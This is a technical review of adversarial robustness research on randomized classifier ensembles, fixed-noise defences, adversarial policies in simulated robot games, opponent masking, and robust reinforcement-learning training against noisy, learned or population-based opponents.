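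For the simulated robots, adapting the attack made no clear difference. Sun and colleagues ran four attacks on each of two S-PPO agents, with and without allowing for the noise. In six of the eight comparisons, the adapted attack was slightly weaker. For example, the walking robot scored 1,077 under ordinary PA-AD and 1,224 under the adapted version. PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQNs, so the gradients with and without noise may point in much the same direction, in which case allowing for the noise would give the attacker little new information.

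### An averaged attack that missed

Instead of adding noise, a defender can choose at random between several networks. Pinot and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, to test their theorem that mixing classifiers can beat any single classifier. They adversarially trained one classifier, then trained a second in the ordinary way on pictures altered to fool the first. For each picture, the defence used the first classifier with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

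Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the mixture's accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On clean pictures, the mixture's accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.83. The attack took the random choice into account. Because the mixture had only two classifiers, the attack could compute the average loss exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

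The averaged attack was still too weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, built new mixtures by the same method and attacked them differently. On CIFAR-10, one of these mixtures was 61.1 per cent accurate under the averaged attack but only 40.7 per cent accurate under the new one. Adversarial training alone reached 45.7 per cent. The same reversal occurred with all five kinds of network they tried on CIFAR-10, and on three other sets of pictures. When they varied the probability of using each classifier, accuracy against the new attack was highest if they always used the adversarially trained one instead of mixing.

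An attack that follows the gradient of the average loss can do worse than one aimed at a single classifier. Suppose that two classifiers have straight borders at right angles to each other, each at a distance of 0.9 from the picture, and that the attacker can move the picture by 1. The defender chooses between the classifiers with equal probability. Pushing the picture straight at one border fools that classifier, so this attack works half the time. The gradient of the average loss, however, points midway between the directions to the two borders. A push of 1 along it moves the picture only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, towards each border and fools neither classifier.

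Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each, it estimates the smallest change that would move the input across the classifier's border and combines this with the perturbation so far. It keeps the result only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. ARC is therefore guided by how often the mixture is wrong, while the averaged attack is guided by the loss. The difference also showed when Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the averaged attack from ten random starting points and kept the perturbation with the highest average loss. The mixture's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1 to 63.0 per cent, although the extra searching should have lowered it.

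Simple arithmetic could have raised the alarm about the original result. As Dbouk and Shanbhag note in their later paper, the second classifier has no robustness of its own, so an attacker can fool it on every picture. The attacker can fool the first classifier on at least 58 per cent of pictures. By concentrating on the first classifier for those pictures and on the second for the rest, the attacker succeeds at least

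$$0.58 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.2 \approx 0.55$$

of the time. The mixture's true accuracy under attack could therefore be at most about 0.45, well below the 0.55 that Pinot and colleagues measured.

Choosing among networks at random remained vulnerable even when the networks were made more different from each other. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with a method that aims to stop attacks on one network from working on another. Each was about 87 per cent accurate under attacks on the other two, but defenceless against attacks on itself. If an attacker could fool only one network at a time, choosing among them at random would give an accuracy of about 67 per cent. Accuracy was 43.4 per cent under the averaged attack and 14.9 per cent under ARC, so a single perturbation could often fool several networks.

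Dbouk and Shanbhag later built a better mixture by adding networks one at a time, training each on attacks against the whole mixture so far, including itself. With five small networks, accuracy under ARC was 47.4 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for one adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 73.2 to 76.3 per cent. Much of the gain under ARC did not require the new method, since five networks given ordinary adversarial training from different random starts reached 45.8 per cent when the defender chose among them at random.

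Choosing a network at random mainly saved computation. With four small networks, the new mixture was 46.4 per cent accurate under attack, while a competing method that combined the outputs of four networks was 46.3 per cent accurate. The mixture needed only a quarter of the computation because it ran one network at a time.

All these mixtures classify single images. A game agent could also choose among several policies, but it would have to decide how often to switch. If it picked one policy for the whole game, an opponent might recognise that policy from its early moves and switch to the matching attack. Drawing a new policy before every move would prevent this, but could interrupt plans that take several moves. An opponent trained on wins and losses would avoid the flaw in the averaged attack, because it would be maximising its actual success rate, though it could still get stuck on a mediocre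 strategy.

### Defences with the noise fixed in advance

To test whether unpredictability protects a network, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, removed it from three defences on CIFAR-10 and kept everything else the same. They reset the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, so the defence added the same noise each time. They then attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD.

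For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the classifier voted over at least five noisy copies of the input. This suggests that the protection came from combining the answers for several nearby inputs, and that it didn't matter whether the attacker could predict the noise. Another defence adds noise to an image, then adjusts it step by step to look more like the training images. Its random and fixed versions performed almost identically at every attack size tested.

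The last defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that can turn noise into realistic pictures. The version with fixed noise was 67 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 88 per cent for the original. A version that alternated between two fixed noise patterns reached 83 per cent, and one with three patterns matched the original.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the deterministic step of removing the noise. The other 21 points may arise because an attacker who cannot predict the noise has to find a change that works against several patterns, which is harder. They may also arise because the changing noise interfered with PGD, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap. The failure of the averaged attack on mixtures is a reason not to treat the 88 per cent as final.

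S-DQN also removes the noise from noisy copies of each observation and then takes a vote, so its protection may be similar to that of these classifiers. Its score in Pong without an attack was 18.2 with one copy per observation, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with 100. Attacking a version with fixed noise would show how much of its robustness depends on the noise being unpredictable.

Fixing the seed loses the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing, because the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know which noise was drawn. An attacker who knows the fixed noise can tailor a perturbation to it. This knowledge made little difference in the experiments on smoothing, but attacks designed to exploit it might do better.

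A fixed defence is much easier to test than a randomised one. The same input always gives the same output, so a researcher can search a small region exhaustively and compare the results with those of a gradient attack. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a deterministic defence that others had already broken, running a grid search over slices of one to six dimensions around each picture. A single run of PGD found only 63 per cent of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95 per cent. On an undefended network the figures were 92 and 98 per cent, so the defence had made weaknesses harder for PGD to find without removing them.

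### Attackers who can try again

Randomness can make a defence worse if the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a random classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$ and $N = 20$ this is 0.36, so an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of fooling the classifier at least once. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so if it gets the image right once, submitting the image again achieves nothing.

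Voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each noisy copy of an image has a 60 per cent chance of getting the right label and a 40 per cent chance of getting one particular wrong label. A majority vote of 100 copies is right 97.3 per cent of the time, but the chance that 20 votes in a row are all right is only 58 per cent. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouping them into votes of different sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of attempts grew.

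This threat is greatest when an attacker can easily make many attempts and a single success is valuable. A player who faces a Go program online may be able to start as many games as they like. If a trap works in 5 per cent of games, 20 games give the player a 64 per cent chance of at least one win, but the expected win rate is still 5 per cent. Noise could therefore still be worthwhile for a rating or a long match, which depend on the win rate. Against a deterministic program, by contrast, a player who has found a winning sequence of moves can repeat it to win every game, as long as the program's search is also repeatable.

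Within a single game, the attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from an error. Suppose that tampering causes a wrong action with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of the other steps. If one wrong action in five steps is enough to lose the game, the attacker succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If all five actions must be wrong, the attacker succeeds only 0.2 per cent of the time. In Pong, the agent can often correct a wrong paddle movement on the next frame if the ball is still far away. In Go, one bad move can lose a whole group of stones.

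However, a Go player cannot retry within a game as freely as an attacker can resubmit an image. Each attempt uses up moves and changes the position, and a failed trap may leave the player too far behind to set another.

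## Hiding the opponent from the victim in simulated robot games

The opponent in a two-player game can change the victim's observations by far more than smoothing can protect against. A defender can reduce the opponent's influence by giving the victim less information about the opponent. Gleave and colleagues removed this information entirely by replacing the victim's view of its opponent with a constant. The victim then won almost every game against an adversary that had beaten it 86 per cent of the time, but it lost far more often to a normal opponent.

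### The attack

The experiments used four games in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and victims that other researchers had trained by self-play. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers each try to stay standing until the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints.

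The adversary starts from scratch and trains for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the victim, which takes about eight hours on four processor cores. It is rewarded only for winning, not for blocking or wrestling in the usual way. In You Shall Not Pass, it learns to fall to the ground in a contorted position and wins 86 per cent of games this way, while the normal blocker, trained by self-play, wins 47 per cent. The adversary doesn't touch the runner, according to AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020).

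In Kick and Defend, a goalkeeper that never stands up wins 93 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for a normal goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, an adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learns to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim falls over in 88 per cent of games when it tries to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversaries win only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than normal opponents do.

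The 86 per cent figure comes from the best of five training runs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the same runner eight times, and the average win rate was just above 50 per cent. They attribute the difference to the starting conditions of each run. An average adversary is therefore hardly better than the normal blocker. But an attacker can train several adversaries and keep the best one, so the 86 per cent figure better shows how exploitable the runner is.

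### Opponents that are merely unfamiliar

The runner had never met a blocker that lies on the ground, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently strange opponent would beat it. They tried one opponent that moves at random and another that applies no force to its joints. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, but 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, where the kicker can lose simply by missing the goal.

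They also recorded the activations in each victim's network, the values it computes on the way to its output, while the victim played a normal opponent. They then fitted a statistical model to these values and used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. The activations were most unusual against the adversary, but only slightly less unusual against the random opponent. Yet the random opponent almost never beat the runner.

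The adversary must therefore have found particular unfamiliar poses that make the runner fail. Similarly, random noise added to observations usually does much less harm than a chosen perturbation of the same size.

### Replacing the opponent with a constant

The adversary could be winning because its body gets in the runner's way, or because the sight of its body makes the runner's network choose bad actions. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues *masked* the runner by replacing the numbers that describe the opponent's position with fixed values, taken from a typical position at the start of a game. They didn't retrain the runner or the adversary, and the runner could still observe its own body. The table shows the percentage of games the runner won.

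| Runner | Against the adversary | Against the normal blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 14 | 53 |
| Masked | 99 | 22 |

The masked runner has the same weights and faces the same adversary as the unmasked one, but it wins 99 per cent of games instead of 14. Nearly all the adversary's wins therefore depend on what the runner sees, rather than on the adversary's body getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games.

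*Defending against Adversarial Policies in Reinforcement Learning with Alternating Training*, a later project on the same game, suggests that the runner's network reacts so badly because it has learned to rely on a misleading cue. The network has no labels showing which inputs describe the runner's body and which describe the opponent's. If the two robots' poses were correlated during training, the runner may have learned to use the opponent's pose to keep its own balance. This explanation would fit the masking result, but the project did not test it directly.

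Some of the adversaries the project trained won without touching the runner, while others tripped it. Masking stops an opponent's appearance from influencing the runner, but it can't prevent a trip and may make one easier because the runner can't see the opponent.

This probably explains the masked runner's poor results against the normal blocker from self-play, which does get in the way. An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average by having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner's network had not learned to ignore its view of the opponent when facing the adversary, so the same information that helped it against the normal blocker badly hurt its results.

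### How masking compares with random noise

Masking is the extreme case of degrading an input, because the masked numbers carry no information about the opponent at all. Random noise removes only part of it. Suppose that one coordinate of the opponent's body normally varies with standard deviation $s$, and the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of the variation in the noisy number that still comes from the opponent is

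$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = s$ the share is a half, and with $\sigma = 3s$ it is a tenth. The mask reduces it to zero.

However, the mask also disrupts the network less than heavy noise does. At $\sigma = 3s$ the noisy number varies about 3.2 times as much as the original did in training, so the runner would often see the opponent in impossible poses, while a masked runner always sees it in an ordinary starting position. Noise could therefore give worse results than either full sight or full masking, especially if the runner had never trained with it. The simulated robots of Sun and colleagues coped fairly well with noise added only during play, but they were walking and hopping without an opponent.

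The masking result is good evidence that the adversary influences the runner through the runner's observations, where a defender could add noise. It doesn't show that moderate noise would block this influence. The noise averages to zero, so the adversary's pose still shifts the average of what the runner sees.

### An attacker who knows about the mask

The 99 per cent figure measures resistance to a fixed attack, because the adversary had trained against a runner that could see it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against a runner fine-tuned to beat the old one, but not against the masked runner. No one seems to have published such a test since. The closest experiment is in *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), where the researchers blinded the adversary instead of the victim to test whether it could still win by predicting the victim's behaviour.

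Even without that experiment, masking clearly leaves the runner very exploitable. An attacker who knows about the mask can use the normal blocker, which wins 78 per cent of games against the masked runner without further training. That is the highest known win rate against the masked runner, compared with 86 per cent against the unmasked one. This small improvement could disappear if someone trained blockers specifically against the masked runner and searched for its worst opponent as carefully as Gleave and colleagues searched for the original runner's.

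A new adversary could no longer affect the masked runner's actions by adopting strange poses, only by touching it. Wu and colleagues' attack gives the adversary an extra reward for changing the victim's actions. Against a masked runner, that reward would mostly encourage physical contact, so the new adversary might end up looking much more like a normal blocker.

The defender could also mask the runner at random. Suppose it applies the mask in a third of games and keeps its choice secret. Using the figures in the table, the runner would win

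$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 14 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 99 \approx 42 \text{ per cent}$$

of games against the adversary and about 43 per cent against the normal blocker. Its worst result against these two opponents would be 42 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if it never used the mask and 22 per cent if it always did. This is the kind of benefit that game theory predicts from mixing two policies with different weaknesses. But the calculation covers only two opponents, and Gleave and colleagues did not test such a mixture. An adversary trained against it might learn to recognise the masked runner from its first few steps and then choose between lying down and blocking.

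### A replication with mixed results

The Safe RL Team repeated the experiments with its own adversaries in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its adversary won 71 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, again by falling to the ground, and masking again defeated it. According to the paper's text, the masked runner wins 99.2 per cent of games against the adversary, but its win rate against the normal blocker falls from 50.9 to 19.3 per cent. The paper's table instead gives 99.4 per cent against the adversary and a fall from 48.9 to 25.1 per cent against the normal blocker. The team doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both sets of figures closely match the original result.

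Masking failed in the other games. In Kick and Defend, the three kickers won 60, 41 and 61 per cent of games against a motionless goalkeeper when they could see it, but 1 per cent or less when masked. The motionless goalkeeper wasn't attacking, so the mask itself must have disrupted the kickers. In Sumo Ants, masking cut the victims' win rates against a motionless opponent from 60–71 per cent to 14–43 per cent.

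Results against the adversaries were erratic. One masked kicker won 59 per cent of games against one adversary and less than 1 per cent against another. (The team also writes that masked victims won less than 4 per cent of games against every other model, which its own table contradicts.)

The team blames the way the mask fixes the opponent's position. In these other games, the victim observes that position relative to its own. If the kicker steps 1 metre towards a goalkeeper 5 metres away, the distance should fall to 4 metres. If the mask keeps it at 5, the goalkeeper seems to have moved back 1 metre. However far the kicker walks, the goalkeeper seems to stay 5 metres away, which never happens in normal play.

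According to the team, Gleave and colleagues avoided this by updating the imaginary opponent's relative position as the victim moved, so that the opponent stayed in one place. Their paper mentions only a "static value", which could mean a fixed place in the arena or a fixed distance from the victim. The team didn't update the position because it considered this implausible when the environment is a black box. That seems a weak objection to using the update as a defence, since it requires only the victim's own movements, which a defender could normally track, and would reveal nothing about the real opponent.

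If the team's explanation is right, a defender has to choose carefully what replaces the hidden information. A constant that conflicts with the victim's own movements is itself a corrupted input and can do as much harm as an attack. Adding independent noise to each joint position could cause a similar problem, because the noisy positions would describe a body whose parts don't fit together.

### How much of the observation the opponent controls

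Masking takes away all the numbers in the victim's observation that the opponent controls. Gleave and colleagues also tested whether a victim is safer when the opponent controls fewer of these numbers. A humanoid opponent controls 24 and an ant controls 15. In Sumo Humans, the adversaries won 87, 63 and 44 per cent of games against the three victims, but no adversary in Sumo Ants won more than 12 per cent. The Safe RL Team's attack on the ants also failed.

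This fits the general finding that networks with more inputs are easier to attack, but the comparison covers only two kinds of robot, which also differ in other ways. For instance, a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a humanoid, so a bad action may matter less. In the earlier geometric argument, an attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be only about a quarter larger for 24 numbers than for 15. That argument concerns small perturbations and may not apply here, but it gives little reason to expect such a large drop in win rates.

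Results from Pong suggest that a small number of inputs is not enough to protect a victim. Wu and colleagues also attacked an agent in a simulated version of the game, where each player observes only the two paddles and the ball. Adversaries trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues won about 90 per cent of games, and those trained with the newer attack won nearly all of them. These win rates don't show whether the adversaries confused the victim or played better. Masking the opponent's paddle would help to distinguish the two.

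### The missing experiments with noise

No published experiment seems to add increasing amounts of random noise to a victim's view of an adversarial policy. Wu and colleagues mention noise in a network's weights as an existing defence but didn't test it. They argue that such defences are designed for attacks on the environment and don't carry over easily to adversarial opponents.

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) call randomized smoothing "not applicable" because their threat model does not let anyone perturb the environment. This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from smoothing, which assumes small changes to the observations. But a defender can still add noise to its own agent's inputs without changing the environment, and experiments are needed to show whether this helps.

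Those experiments would need a new adversary for each level of noise. Testing the old adversary against a noisy runner would probably make noise look better than it is, just as the masked runner's 99 per cent makes masking look better than it is. The experiments would also need to include the normal blocker, because a defence that stops the runner from dodging gives the attacker an easier way to win.

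## Training against noisy, varied or adversarial opponents

A defender can change the opponents that the agent practises against instead of adding noise to its inputs or masking them. The finished agent then plays without noise and avoids the errors that noise causes. In self-play, both sides develop similar habits and rarely leave the positions those habits lead to, so an attacker can look for blunders in other positions. A practice opponent that sometimes errs takes the agent to some of those positions, much as slips do in trembling-hand equilibrium.

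### How far random moves reach

Random errors work best close to normal play. Suppose that the practice opponent in a board game has 200 legal moves and chooses uniformly among them 10 per cent of the time. At a given turn it makes one particular odd move, which it would never choose deliberately, with probability 0.1/200 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 games. A million training games would include that move about 500 times, which may well be enough to learn from. Two particular odd moves appear together once in 4 million games, and three once in 8 billion. For an attack that needs 20 of them, the probability is

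$$\left(\frac{0.1}{200}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-66}.$$

More noise doesn't solve the problem, because even an opponent that played entirely at random would produce the sequence with a probability of only about $10^{-46}$. The agent would also learn very little about competent play from such an opponent.

This calculation illustrates the difficulty but does not prove that noise is useless, because many different sequences may serve an attacker equally well and some attacks may need only a few odd moves. Even if $10^{40}$ sequences worked, though, a practice opponent with 10 per cent noise would play one of them in only about one game in $10^{26}$. A learned adversary has an advantage because it can build on partial success. If each of the 20 moves brought a noticeable benefit of its own, the adversary could find them one at a time, in about 2,000 games each, or 40,000 in all. Real attacks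 seldom give such clear feedback, but an adversary still doesn't have to find all the moves at once by luck.

Gleave and colleagues' randomly moving blocker almost never beat the runner, so practice against it would have exposed very little of the runner's weakness to a trained adversary.

The closest test of noisy practice opponents comes from simulated air combat. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023), agents trained by self-play against an enemy with an adjustable exploration parameter. Higher values made the enemy less skilled. Each agent then fought 1,000 times against an enemy trained without self-play.

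| Exploration parameter | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 726 | 99 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 753 | 102 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 758 | 109 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 574 | 309 | 117 |

The small rise in wins up to 0.5 could easily be chance, and losses rose slightly too. At 0.9 the practice enemy was so poor that the agent lost three times as often. The test enemy had not trained to beat any of these agents, so the figures measure ordinary skill and are weak evidence of how exploitable the agents are.

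Adding noise to the practice opponent's weights could have a different effect from making it play random moves. If the defender draws the noise once per game, the same altered network chooses every move, so the odd moves follow a pattern and the calculation above no longer applies. But nothing steers this pattern towards the agent's weaknesses, and heavy noise would make the opponent play badly. No one seems to have published a direct test of weight noise in practice opponents.

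### Learned disturbances

An adversary that learns can aim its disturbances. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to run, hop, swim and balance a pole while a second network pushed them at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. In their method, RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two take turns learning, starting with the robot, while the other is held fixed.

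When the pole was tilting and the cart stood still, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay underneath. Random pushes would seldom be so well aimed and timed.

RARL did not reduce clean reward much on any task, and sometimes raised it. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854 with RARL and 5,418 without it, and the best half-cheetah, a flat robot with two legs, scored 5,444 with RARL and 5,093 without it. The best scores on the other three tasks hardly changed. Pinto and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which they froze each finished robot and trained a new adversary to push it. The RARL robots did better than ordinary ones, but the ordinary robots had trained without any pushes, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from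 aiming the pushes.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the robot's actions instead. In one version, the adversary's action $\bar{a}$ replaces the robot's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, which resembles a sudden shove. In the other, the robot always carries out the blend

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a},$$

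which acts more like a change in the robot's weight. They used $\alpha = 0.1$ for both. In most tasks both versions beat the comparison agent, with and without disturbances. The comparison agent had explored with random noise in its own weights, and the version with replaced actions did too, so its advantage came on top of anything the weight noise contributed.

The improvement from replaced actions disappeared when the adversary was used only to calculate the updates and did not actually interfere with the robot's actions during training. Giving the adversary more updates than the robot also led to worse results. On the pole-balancing task, the robot trained with replaced actions did worse than the ordinary one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been strong enough on that task to stop the robot from ever solving it.

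They tested the finished robots with random actions and altered masses, but did not train an adversary against them. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later tried the version with replaced actions and found that it lacked robustness.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random and learned disturbances more directly, in card games where an adversary removes some of a player's legal actions. In versions of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, the learned adversary had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. If this trend continues, random disturbances will be a worse substitute for an attacker in larger games. However, the victims did not recover with further training, so exposure to a strong disturbance doesn't always produce resistance to it.

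### Later tests of a single adversary

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that training against one adversary did not consistently make robots more robust and left them highly exploitable by new adversaries. To explain why, they describe a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north at a particular point, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction.

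Random gusts don't prepare the robot for a steady wind either, because they tend to cancel out. A hundred gusts of strength 1 from random sides typically add up to a push of about 10, while a hundred from the same side add up to 100. To learn that a steady wind could come from either side, the robot needs to practise against several adversaries that push in different ways. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train a population of adversaries and draw one at random for each practice run. This made three kinds of simulated robot more robust than training against a single adversary did.

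But it was only about as good as *domain randomization*, which randomly changes physical properties such as mass and friction for each practice run. Domain randomization also has a weakness, since an agent trained for a good average can do badly in some conditions in order to do well in others. Random variation can evidently be good practice when the designer knows which few quantities will vary. A robot's mass and friction can change in only so many ways, whereas a board game has an enormous number of possible move sequences.

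Other comparisons have also favoured random variation over RARL. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) gives each method's worst score across a range of simulated conditions, averaged over ten training runs. The table also includes M2TD3, which trains for the worst conditions in the range. The numbers after the robots' names mark different versions of a task.

| Task | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
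|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | −1.77 | 1.64 | 4.13 |
| Ant 3 | −2.38 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | −0.70 | 2.12 | 2.61 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | −0.81 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Hopper 2 | 3.34 | 4.68 | 5.33 |

RARL has the lowest score in every row, but it ran on an older learning algorithm than the other two methods, so comparing the last two columns is fairer. In those columns, training for the worst case beat random variation in four of the five rows. The ranking also depends on the implementation. In *RRLS* (2024), a suite of similar tests, RARL had a better worst-case score than domain randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but not on the other tasks.

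One problem with RARL is that the adversary can learn faster than the robot. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), its disturbances then become too aggressive and destabilize training. Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust training methods, including RARL and domain randomization, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard training on average, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew. The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it helped.

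### Practising against many opponents

Random disturbances are a weak test of robustness as well as a weak form of training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), robots trained against one adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions. The advantage of training against a group of adversaries became clear when each trained robot faced a new adversary trained specifically against it. Only the most damaging adversaries in the group learned at each stage. When all of them learned, the robot performed badly even against the worst adversary in its own training group. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), which refine RARL in other ways, also test frozen agents against newly trained adversaries.

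An opponent in a two-player game can probably choose from a wider range of strategies than an adversary that only pushes a robot. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tests whether a larger set of practice opponents helps in two simple games. In the first, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. The agent trains against $n$ opponents that start with different random weights but otherwise learn in the same way. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so the total compute is $n+1$ times that of the agent's own training.

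Czempin and Gleave then froze the agents and trained new attackers against them. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Against agents trained with 80 practice opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps, but training those agents took about 80 times as much computation. Each further increase in the number of opponents helped less.

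Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average score fell after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training became unstable, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the longer attacks. Training with a population made attackers need more training before they first succeeded, but it didn't remove the weakness. That delay could be useful if the attacker can play only a limited number of games, for instance through an online service that restricts access.

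In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The attack succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 signals. The signals had no effect on the game, so an ideal player would ignore them, but they could confuse agents trained by self-play. Training against just two opponents largely fixed this, and the resulting agent did about as well under attack as a self-play agent did against its normal opponent. Training against 16 opponents offered no clear improvement over two. Attackers that trained for twice as long as the agent gained only a modest advantage. A defender who knew about the signals could also have masked them without playing any worse.

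Pong agents benefited from varied opponents too. In *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), an opponent learning to beat a standard DQN reached the maximum score of 21 within about 1 million steps. Agents trained against a pool or a succession of opponents were harder to beat, even for opponents that trained for 6 million steps, and became more robust with further training. In Go, however, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries beat KataGo networks that had trained on earlier attacks.

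### Unpredictable opponents and strong ones

Practice opponents need to be good enough to punish mistakes as well as different from each other. A project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, tried to make them more varied in You Shall Not Pass by using an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, the bonus is proportional to

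$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.)

In one set-up, the runner played half its games against a normal blocker and half against a single learning adversary, with no entropy bonus. In a second, five learning adversaries shared the adversarial half, and training included the bonus. Some new behaviour appeared, such as doing the splits or knocking the runner down with a hand. But runners from the second set-up lost easily to adversaries from either set-up, and its adversaries couldn't beat runners from the first.

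The bonus may not be the cause, because the number of adversaries changed at the same time. If all five appeared equally often, each played in only a tenth of the runner's games instead of half, so each may have had too little practice. To isolate the bonus's effect, the project would also have needed to test five adversaries without the bonus, or one with it.

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, choose opponents for their strength. They call their method "perturbation-based", a term from the mathematics of optimisation, but the perturbation is a choice of opponent and not random noise. Several pairs of agents train at once, one for each side of the game. At every round, each agent plays all the candidates for the other side and then trains against the one that does best against it. For agent $x_i$, this opponent is

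$$v_i = \arg\max_{y_j} f(x_i, y_j),$$

where $f(x_i, y_j)$ is the average score of opponent $y_j$ against $x_i$.

In rock-paper-scissors, simple self-play never settles, because each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest play. The method of Zhong and colleagues settles close to the optimal mixture of moves. They prove that it approaches an equilibrium in a class of mathematically simple games, though the proof doesn't extend to neural networks. In a small soccer game, the board game Gomoku and four-legged robot sumo, it produced higher-rated agents than self-play against the latest, the best or a random past agent. Random past agents gave the slowest learning in soccer, because many of them were weak. Noise that weakens a practice opponent could slow learning in the same way.

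These comparisons gave each agent the same amount of experience, but the methods used different amounts of computing. Training eight pairs of sumo agents took almost 21 hours, compared with about 2.4 hours for ordinary self-play. The ratings also came from a tournament among the trained agents, with no new attackers, so they show that the agents played better on average but not that they were less exploitable.

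### Noise on the learner, with clean opponents

Training is harder for an agent when noise affects it but not its opponents. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DreamerV3 agent this way for a robot competition. The agent had noisy observations and actions, and sometimes lost track of the puck. Its opponents had none of these problems and came from a pool of up to 25 frozen agents, including aggressive and defensive ones.

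Orsula also trained an agent in the same way but only against the competition's standard opponent. It beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, compared with 6.1 to 0.2 for the self-play agent, but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7. Varied opponents clearly mattered, but there was no comparison agent without noise, so we don't know what effect the noise had.

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) reports that Orsula's team came second in the tournament. When the organisers tested the entries on separate skills, observation noise had little effect because most teams filtered it out. Losing track of the puck and disturbances to its motion did far more harm.

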